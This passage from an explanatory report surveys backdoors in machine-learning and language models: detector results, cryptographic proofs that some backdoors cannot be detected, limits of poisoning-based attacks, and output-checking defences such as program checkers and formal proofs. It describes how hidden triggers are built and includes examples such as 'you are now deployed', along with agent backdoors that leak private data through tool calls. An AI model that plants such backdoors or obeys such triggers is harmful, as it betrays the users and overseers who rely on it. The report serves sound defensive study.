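The backdoors in that round were unusually easy to find. Each linked a fixed phrase to a fixed reply, and the models had learned both so thoroughly that the start of either could prompt the rest. After the word "mercury", one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, found the replies by starting an answer with each token in the vocabulary and checking whether the rest followed with near certainty. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older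 search methods.

The secret test set had only 12 models. If half had backdoors, a random ranking would have separated the two groups perfectly about once in 924 tries, so the result was very unlikely to be luck. But a detector that misses one backdoor in five would still have had a 26% chance of catching all six.

In the next language-model round, the organisers used triggers that changed the meaning of a reply instead of producing a fixed one, for example by adding an advertisement after a correct answer. BAIT's search relies on the reply having the same wording each time, but these models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question. Reese and colleagues list no score for this round in their table of trigger-inversion results. They also note that the programme hardly tested some kinds of trigger, such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

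Later work has narrowed the problem. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in tests that included larger models than any in TrojAI. Matsuoka considers it valuable as one layer of protection but says it can't certify a large frontier model.

Haselhorst and colleagues made some progress on triggers defined by meaning, using a clean model trained to imitate the suspect model. One suspect drops its safeguards when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. For that suspect, the method picked out prompts that ask a model to play an old-fashioned character to get around its rules. For another, with the trigger DEPLOYMENT, the top group of prompts contained phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these prompts set off either backdoor, so an inspector would still have to find the exact trigger to prove the backdoor existed.

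These results show that "obsolete" is too strong a word for searches of small models with fixed triggers, but they don't overturn the wider conclusion, because both groups chose the backdoors themselves and tested a few dozen models at most. Nobody has put either method through a sealed test like NIST's.

Agents remain the largest gap. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that act through an agent's tool calls, the requests it sends to other software. It cites one attack that sends a user's private information to the attacker in what looks like an ordinary search request, and reports that two commonly used guard programs failed to stop it. In another attack it cites, the backdoor changes the agent's intermediate steps but not its final answer, so a lender that checked only the answers would miss the attack.

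## Mathematical limits on detecting tampering

NIST tested the detectors available at the time, and a detector that fails on one kind of backdoor may succeed once its developers improve it. Cryptographers have found that this improvement has a limit for some kinds of model. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be, an attacker can plant a backdoor that defeats every practical detector, including future ones. Other researchers have proved that weaker attackers can't hide their backdoors as well.

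### What a proof of undetectability claims

Suppose one developer trains a model honestly and another plants a backdoor while training the same kind of model. A tester receives one of the two models and runs a program A on it, which either raises an alarm or stays silent. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient program A satisfies

|Pr[A raises an alarm on the tampered model] − Pr[A raises an alarm on the honest model]| ≤ negl(n)

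Here n is roughly the length of the attacker's secret key. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The term negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows. A detector that flags 5% of honest models therefore flags almost exactly 5% of tampered ones, and its ROC-AUC is 0.5.

Each proof applies to a stated kind of access, either black-box or white-box, and assumes that some problem has no efficient solution. A fast algorithm for that problem would void the proof. Digital signatures and encrypted connections rely on the same kinds of assumption, so such an algorithm could also undermine their security.

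### A signature as the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the founding work on the subject, opens with the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm secretly sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank's model approves them. The backdoor works on any application, and only the firm can work out the right changes.

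To build it, the attacker treats each input as three parts: the ordinary content w, a single bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a stretch σ long enough to hold a digital signature. The attacker then adds a signature check to the finished model h:

- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), the new model gives the answer y
- otherwise it gives the same answer as h

The new model contains only the public key, and the attacker keeps the private key needed for signing.

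Suppose a tester has an efficient program that finds an input on which the two models differ. They differ only where the signature check succeeds, so that input must contain a valid signature. The tester never had the private key, so the program has forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, no such program exists, and the two models give the same answer on every input the tester can find. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, because cryptographers can build signatures from any of them.

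This backdoor would defeat some of the lender's simpler tests. If the trigger were a fixed phrase, the lender could expose it by pasting text from last month's applications into one that deserves refusal. But a signature covers the rest of the application, so it stops being valid when pasted into another. Loan officers who found all five forced approvals would see no common phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that someone who collects many triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

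But the proof covers only inputs that the tester makes up. The attacker's own applications contain valid signatures, so a lender that ran a clean reference copy on every real application would find the five disagreements. The bank in the example has no clean copy because the firm trained its only model. The attack also works only if the input has room for a signature, typically several hundred bits. A photograph has plenty of room, but a form with ten numbers has hardly any. An inspector who can read the weights may well notice that part of the network checks signatures.

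### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result for testers with white-box access, but it applies to much simpler models. One of these, called random Fourier features, computes

h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ·x means multiplying each input number by the matching number in gᵢ and adding up the results. The developer draws every gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ.

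The attacker picks a secret list of numbers s and draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that gᵢ·s always falls very close to a half-integer such as 3.5. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle inside that cosine by 2π × 3.5 = 7π. Shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign, so every term in the sum reverses and a refusal becomes an approval.

To anyone who doesn't know s, the numbers gᵢ look like ordinary random draws. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids called lattices. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently, and they base newer encryption methods on them. The backdoor therefore stays hidden from a customer who supplies the training data, receives all the weights and checks that the firm carried out every training step correctly.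 The firm tampers only with the random numbers, so the customer can block this attack by supplying those numbers.

Most networks have several layers, all of them trained, so this theorem doesn't cover them. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. The same secret s also works on every input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original learns s.

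Many models have adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the model's answer even when nobody has planted a backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without s can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the backdoor provides. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden still holds, but the attacker gains little from having the backdoor.

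### Models that honest developers also scramble

An obfuscator makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same answer to every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) use this kind of obfuscation to hide a backdoor in any network, even from a tester who has all the weights. They assume that honest developers also obfuscate their models, to protect trade secrets and private training data.

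The attacker converts the trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, adds a hidden check, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The check feeds part of the input into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a string twice as long that still looks random. The backdoor activates if the generator's output equals a string stored in the circuit.

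Nobody can detect this. If the stored string were truly random, almost certainly no input would produce it, because a generator that takes 128 bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit strings. The check would then never succeed, so the circuit would behave exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. The attacker instead generates the stored string from a secret seed. No efficient test can distinguish that string from a random one, so none can distinguish the attacker's circuit from the clean one either. An added signature check stops observers from copying the trigger.

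Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions inefficient and far from practical. An obfuscated model would be a reason for suspicion until honest developers also obfuscate their models this way.

To extend the method to language models, Kalavasis and colleagues must also assume that the attacker can hide the secret seed in ordinary text. They suggest using typing errors, with a correctly spelled word standing for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would put about 64 misspellings into a loan application, and a reader might notice that many.

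Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), they claim that their backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that even a defender who has the weights can't find an input that activates it. This claim depends on the functions being secure, and it is weaker than a claim of undetectability, since an inspector might recognise the functions without being able to activate the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that a construction of this kind falls short of full white-box undetectability.

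### Deeper networks

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers with several layers. However, they compare the tampered model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* criticizes this as a strong assumption because the comparison leaves out the original model.

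A result by Bogdanov and colleagues for deep networks holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power, provided three conditions are met. The first layer must be a fixed random table that compresses n input numbers into m. In the remaining layers, a small change in the input must not produce a very large change in the output, and a large change must not produce a very small one. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

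Under these conditions, the total variation distance between tampered and honest models is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100, this bound is 0.1, and the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy of 55%. Guessing would give 50%, so the tampering isn't perfectly hidden.

The backdoor's owner also has a secret list of numbers z and can add it to any input x while barely changing the model's output. Two very different inputs then get nearly the same result, which could let a harmful input pass as a harmless one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. Honest models also contain these pairs, although nobody knows where they are, so a tester who found one by years of brute-force search would still have no proof of tampering.

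### Why no detector works against every attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) reaches an impossibility result without using cryptography. In the paper's setup, a fair coin toss determines whether a model is trained on N clean examples or on a set in which an attacker has replaced some of them. The detector has to work out which. Guessing is wrong half the time, so a useful detector should keep its error probability below some α below one half, whatever the clean data and the attack.

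The detector gets the whole training set and an exact description of the distribution of clean data, which makes its task easier. If it fails with this help, a detector that has only the trained model must fail too. The poisoned examples must also come from a very different distribution from the clean ones, with an overlap of at most β.

Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all possibilities, and the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret tenth of them, so that β is 0.1. Any single poisoned example could equally well be clean. The detector can notice only that some examples repeat more often than they should, and, as with shared birthdays in a classroom, repeats are rare until the number of examples approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. If |X| is the number of different examples that could exist, the theorem requires approximately

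N ≥ √(β · |X| · ln(1/2α))

A form with ten fields, ten possible values for each and an approve-or-refuse label allows 20 billion different examples. With β and α both at 0.1, a universal detector needs at least 57,000 training examples, or about six months of the lender's applications. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, it needs more than 10⁹⁴³ training examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no universal detector can do better than guessing.

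The figure for the form is only a minimum, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that a detector exists. Pichler and colleagues prove that one exists when there are enough training examples, but their guarantee is useful only for tiny tables. Even with 200 possible examples, a tenth of the data poisoned and the same α and β, the guarantee requires about 20 million training examples.

In one illustration, a detector reduces each two-number example to a single number and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the results. An attacker who knows how the detector calculates the single numbers can reverse the labels of half the examples and change the original pairs of numbers so that the single numbers keep their usual distribution. The test found nothing unusual in a set of 150 examples altered this way.

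This attacker has to know the detector, whereas the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues defeat all efficient detectors at once. The theorem therefore does not rule out detectors that assume something about the attack, and successful detectors make such assumptions. *Neural Cleanse*, for example, assumes that the trigger is small.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A lender that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular application activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

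1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model that gives a different answer from f on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can win by retraining. It labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect model's own answers, trains a new model on them, and repeats this with fresh samples. The new models vote on the input in question, and the defender raises an alarm if the majority answer differs from the suspect model's. In the loan example, ε is 0.0005, so a sample of 100 applications has only about a 5% chance of containing a forced approval. Most of the new models therefore don't learn the backdoor.

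How well this works depends on how complex the models are. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of inputs to which those models can give every possible combination of answers. The best possible defender's error probability is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, until it reaches one half. A simple weighted score with ten inputs has a VC dimension of 11, so the product is 0.0055 and the defender should do well. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary by ARC, the research group behind the theorem. With 10,000 weights the product is about 5, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the defender will do better than chance.

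The theorem also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. An attacker who could choose it could take two models that agree almost everywhere, call one the original, and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. No one could tell from the models which was the original. The lender's attacker chose the phrase, so the theorem gives the lender no guarantee.

These results assume the defender has unlimited computing time. Christiano and colleagues also prove that if a program can efficiently learn a class of models from examples, a defender can efficiently recognise triggers in those models. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once, provided every possible input is equally likely, which is not true of real loan applications. For general circuits, which can express roughly what neural networks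 can, an attacker can use obfuscation to make efficient defence impossible. ARC suggests that records of the training process might still help, since the attacker's secret key would make the tampering easy to recognise.

### A detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector for image classifiers, with a proof that it will catch certain attacks. The detector takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it many times, records the labels the model gives, and averages the results over the classes. In a clean model with four classes, each label gets about a quarter of the total, because most noisy images keep their own label. A backdoor with a small, robust trigger creates a region near every image where the model gives the attacker's label, so that label's share rises.

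To decide how large a share is suspicious, the inspector trains a few clean models on a small set of trusted data and sets an alarm threshold s. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the images, σ is the strength of the noise, and π is the lowest share of noisy triggered images that still get the attacker's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1 and s = 0.4, a trigger with π = 0.95 is certain to be caught if Δ is below 1.90. If π is only 0.70, the limit falls to 0.78.

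Xiang and colleagues tested triggers that had Δ up to 0.75 and succeeded more than 90% of the time. On four image collections, the proof covered 98%, 84%, 98% and 40% of the attacks. The detector caught 100%, 100%, 98% and 72% of them, with false positive rates of 0%, 0%, 6% and 10%.

An attacker can avoid the guarantee by using a large or fragile trigger. A digital signature is extremely fragile, because changing one bit makes it invalid, so this theorem doesn't conflict with the impossibility proofs. The method also doesn't cover attacks with several triggers or several target labels.

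### Planting a backdoor by poisoning is a form of learning

Many of the attackers in these theorems rewrite the model or control its random numbers. An attacker who only adds poisoned examples to the training data has less power, and Kaneko proved that such an attacker can't use cryptography to protect against detection.

The proof concerns the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 inputs according to a secret rule and trains a model on them, and the model then responds correctly to triggers that were not among them. The training program has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with 10,000 such examples can run the same program and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If the rule were too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, the attacker's training would have failed too.

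A secret key doesn't change this. If the attacker puts the key in the prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. Otherwise the key can reach the weights only through the labels. The theorem doesn't apply to the cryptographic backdoors because their designers put the secret directly into the weights or the random numbers.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. A later experiment used three published attacks on language models. The table shows how accurately the attacker's and defender's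 models separated new triggers from other inputs when the attacker's training data contained 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% accuracy for guessing.

| Rule for triggers | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of word choices | 90% | 88% |

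Under the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their own training examples right because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

The defender in these experiments already has labelled triggers, which are the hardest thing for a real defender to get. The lender's attacker submits five triggers a month. Even if the lender recognised every one, it would need more than four years to collect 250, the number of poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor.

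A defender can sometimes make its own examples instead. In another experiment, the trigger consisted of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion program to propose inputs and labelled each by whether the backdoored model responded. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when it had the true labels. With three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. A lender that has found one forced approval could similarly edit the application and check which versions the tool still approves.

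### Which attacks the theorems cover

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Queries only | Nobody can forge signatures | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard; one hidden layer, never trained | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
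| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model before obfuscation | Weights | Obfuscation is secure; honest developers use it too | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
| Draguns and colleagues | The weights | Weights | The built-in cryptographic functions are secure | The defender can't find a trigger |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | Fixed random first layer; limits on later layers; whole-number inputs | Every test does only slightly better than guessing |
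| Pichler and colleagues | Part of the training data | Training data and the distribution of clean data | Far more possible examples than training examples | Every detector fails against some attack |
| Christiano and colleagues | The model, but not the trigger | The model and the input in question | Random trigger; few changed answers for the model's complexity | The defender can recognise the trigger |
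| Xiang and colleagues | The whole training process | The model and a few clean examples | One small trigger that survives noise | The detector is certain to raise an alarm |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | Weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The defender can run the attacker's training program | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

None of these theorems gives the chance that a particular scanner will find an ordinary backdoor, such as the yellow square on a stop sign or a phrase planted with 250 documents. The cryptographic proofs apply to attackers who build the model to be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning would usually fail that standard, because existing statistical methods can detect their traces. The theorems that favour the defender don't settle whether the lender's scanner would find a backdoor,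 because the attacker chose the trigger, hid it in text and has given the lender no labelled examples. The lender can estimate the scanner's detection rate only by planting similar backdoors in models like its own and counting how many the scanner finds.

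## Checking each output without trusting the model

The lender can't be sure that its model has no backdoor, and the proofs about undetectable backdoors show that for some kinds of model nobody can. For some tasks this doesn't matter, because users can check each output themselves. If a program gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them, even if an intruder has rewritten the program. A compromised system can therefore produce an output that its user knows to be valid, provided the check doesn't rely on that system.

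### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, turned this idea into a general method. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition. A program checker for a problem receives a program P, an input I and a number k that sets the confidence level. It can run P on I and on other inputs of its choice. It must meet two conditions:

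- if P is right on every input, the checker reports "correct" with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ
- if P is wrong on I, the checker reports "buggy" with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ

With k = 20, the chance of a wrong verdict is less than one in a million. If P is right on I but wrong elsewhere, either verdict is acceptable. The checker must also run much faster than any program that solves the problem, because otherwise the user could just solve the problem again.

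Kompella and Adleman point out that such a check covers the hardware and the operating system as well as the program. The checker only has to establish whether this answer is right, so it works the same way whether an error comes from a flipped bit in memory or a poisoned training set. But the checker has to run on a machine that the intruder doesn't control.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

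Multiplying two tables of numbers, called matrices, takes a lot of arithmetic, and a test that Freivalds published in 1977 checks the result with far less. Suppose a program has to multiply

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where the semicolons separate rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the program returns C = [19 22; 43 51]. The checker picks a random list t of zeros and ones, calculates Bt, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with Ct. If C really is the product, the two always match. There are four possible lists:

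| t | Bt | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Mismatch |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Mismatch |

The wrong product therefore passes one round with probability 1/2. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the test to a product supplied by a language model, explains why no wrong product can have a higher chance of passing. Let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a non-zero entry in row j and column k. With the other numbers in t fixed, changing the kth number from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of Dt. At most one of the two choices can make that entry zero, so at least half of all lists expose the error. Twenty rounds with fresh lists reduce the chance of missing it to about one in a million. The program must commit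 to C before the checker draws t, since a program with access to t could choose a wrong product that passes.

Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. One round of the test takes three million, so twenty rounds take 6% as many as the original calculation. *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for verifying language-model calculations, draws its random numbers from a large set instead of just 0 and 1, so one round misses an error with a probability of at most 1 divided by the size of the set.

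A neural network's work is mostly matrix multiplication, so the lender could use this test to check a hosting company's arithmetic. The test saves time only when the network processes applications in batches. For a single application, a layer multiplies a matrix by one list of numbers, and *Maverick* notes that checking this takes about as long as doing it. Like a cryptographic proof of inference, the test can't reveal a backdoor already in the weights.

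### Correcting a program by asking it about random inputs

Some checkers run the suspect program on additional inputs. Kompella and Adleman's checks aᵇ mod m, the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m, which is the central calculation in RSA encryption. The checker picks a random exponent f, uses the program to compute aᵇ, aᶠ and aᵇ⁺ᶠ modulo m, and tests whether the product of the first two equals the third, modulo m. If the program is correct for most exponents but wrong for b, the test will usually fail. The checker must first establish that the program is correct for most exponents, which it does by testing small ones and working up to larger ones.

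Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went a step further and used the same kind of identity to recover the right answer. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, summarises their method. It works for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). To find f(x), the corrector picks a random r and calculates

P(x + r) − P(r)

It repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

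Suppose P should multiply its input by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. An attacker has altered it to return 0 for the input 10, where the right answer is 70. With r = 60, the corrector runs P on 70 and 60, gets 86 and 16, and subtracts to get 70. Of the 101 possible values of r, only 0 and 10 give a wrong result, because only they make the corrector run P on 10.

The attacker chose the input, but the program receives only random ones, so the trigger almost never reaches it. If P is wrong on a share ε of inputs, then P(x + r) and P(r) are each wrong with probability ε, and at least one is wrong with probability at most 2ε. As long as ε is below 1/4, each try is more likely right than wrong. The chance that most of N tries are wrong is then at most

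e^(−2N(1/2 − 2ε)²)

If a program is wrong on one input in eight, 100 tries reduce the chance of a wrong majority to about 1 in 270,000. If it is wrong on 0.05% of inputs, as with the lender's backdoor, three tries give a wrong majority about three times in a million.

The corrector relies on ε being small, and a companion tester estimates ε without any known answers. It checks that P(x₁) + P(x₂) = P(x₁ + x₂) for random pairs. A program that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would pass this check, so the tester also checks that raising the input by 1 raises the answer by 7. Both methods require the program to give a fixed answer to each input. A dishonest host that saw consecutive queries of 70 and 60 could subtract one from the other to work out which input the customer cared about.

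The method works for multiplication, powers and matrix products because exact identities relate their answers at different inputs. Loan decisions have no such identity, so the right decisions on two random applications don't determine the right decision on a third. Adding random numbers to an application also produces a made-up applicant, perhaps one aged 140.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

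Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) ask in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how much of this carries over to machine learning. They compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any. The defender processes every suspect model the same way, so it doesn't matter whether a backdoor is detectable.

They count the defence as successful if the cleaned model is essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. The attacker then cannot influence particular answers. The defender can check accuracy on a random sample, so it only has to assume that the correct answers follow a certain kind of pattern. This defence allows the attacker to choose the input, as the lender's attacker did, whereas the defence of Christiano and colleagues required a random trigger.

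One of these patterns is a straight-line relationship between the inputs and a numerical answer. Adding a random r to the input could give a result outside the range of possible inputs, so the defender instead draws two random points that lie on a line with the input, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. It runs the model on both points and extends the line through the two outputs back to the original input. If the model outputs 30 at a distance of 2 from the input and 40 at a distance of 4, the cleaned answer is 20. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the cleaned answers.

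This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But the random points are usually far from the input, so small errors grow as the defender extends the line. With n input variables, the guarantee allows errors up to 20n times the model's usual error. For a form with ten fields, guaranteeing an answer within $1,000 of the right one requires a model that is nearly always within $5. If the noise in the true answers is harmless, a second version uses some labelled examples to reduce this growth and to stop an attacker from pushing the average answer up or down. A third version handles polynomial curves, but its errors grow much faster.

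For yes-or-no answers, the method covers "Fourier-heavy" rules, which combine a few strong patterns. If each input is +1 or −1, any rule can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₁x₃ and so on. The rule is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least a threshold τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs are Fourier-heavy. The defender queries the suspect model only to find which products matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled examples. An attacker who changes few answers can't change which products the defender finds.

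The guarantee requires a very accurate model. It holds if the model is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs. For a decision tree with three questions, τ is 1/4, so the model must be right 99.96% of the time. Since τ can't exceed 1 for a yes-or-no rule, no model with an error rate above 0.69% qualifies. The lender's tool gets 5% of applications wrong, and the tax-fraud detector in Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' opening example gets 10% wrong, so the theorem covers neither. The theorem also assumes that every combination of inputs is equally likely.

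Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. They also show that the right answers must follow some pattern. Otherwise, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting labelled examples, and the defender might as well train a new model.

They also explain why randomised smoothing, a simpler remedy, fails. It runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one without noticeably lowering overall accuracy, so the copies get the attacker's answer too. Their own method queries the model at random points, most of which the attacker has left alone.

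### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics now offers the strongest example of valid outputs from systems that nobody needs to trust. A mathematician or an AI model writes a proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a proof checker such as Lean tests each step. The checker's reliability depends on a core small enough for experts to inspect closely, and anyone who doubts it can run a separately written checker on the same proof. Because the checker rejects a proof if a backdoored model inserts a false step, the model's intentions and training data don't affect whether an accepted proof is valid.

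Computer checking now extends to the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, writing about fast ways to check computations, cited it as one that probably no one person could check in full. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, published on October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

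Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, which is false if the minus sign is read in its usual sense. A model could deliberately exploit such a difference in meaning or slip in an extra assumption, though Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses. For the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematician has to read the definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, which is demanding but far less work than reading the 15,000-page proof.

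A lender can use the same approach for the parts of a decision that have an exact rule. If its policy forbids loans whose repayments exceed 40% of income, a few lines of separate software can test every approval against that limit. This would stop forced approvals that break the rule, but not those that only human judgment would reject. The knowledge-graph screen for medical answers is a similar partial check, limited by the quality of its database.

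### A second model for decisions with no cheap check

Whether an applicant will repay, or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, has no proof that a small program could verify. The usual substitute is a second opinion. Suppose the lender runs two models on its 10,000 monthly applications, accepts the decisions on which they agree and sends the rest to loan officers. Each model is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05², or 0.25%, of applications. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share is

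0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95

| Correlation between errors | Wrong decisions on which both agree | Disagreements for officers to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 950 |
| 0.5 | about 260 | 475 |
| 0.8 | 405 | 190 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 |

A second model with a correlation of 0.8 thus removes less than a fifth of the undetected errors, while an independent one removes 95%.

Software engineers worried about relying on a single program's output long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a vote among the programs' outputs determines the result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with the idea again now that language models have made programs easy to write.

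In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

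Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on roughly 127 cases if the failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, often from different universities. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They caution that they studied only one application and that their result doesn't show voting is useless, only that it is less reliable than the theory predicts.

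### Language models that are wrong together

Language models appear to share even more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

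*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the problem for a lender, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common.

Buying more accurate models may not make them better checks on each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. A lender that picked the two highest-scoring models would tend to get two that fail on the same cases. Different types of model can also fail together. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models and a separate type of model built for grading made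 correlated errors, so combining them gained little.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that when models consistently make the same error, no contradiction appears. A check for disagreement will therefore miss the error.

### The same poison in both models

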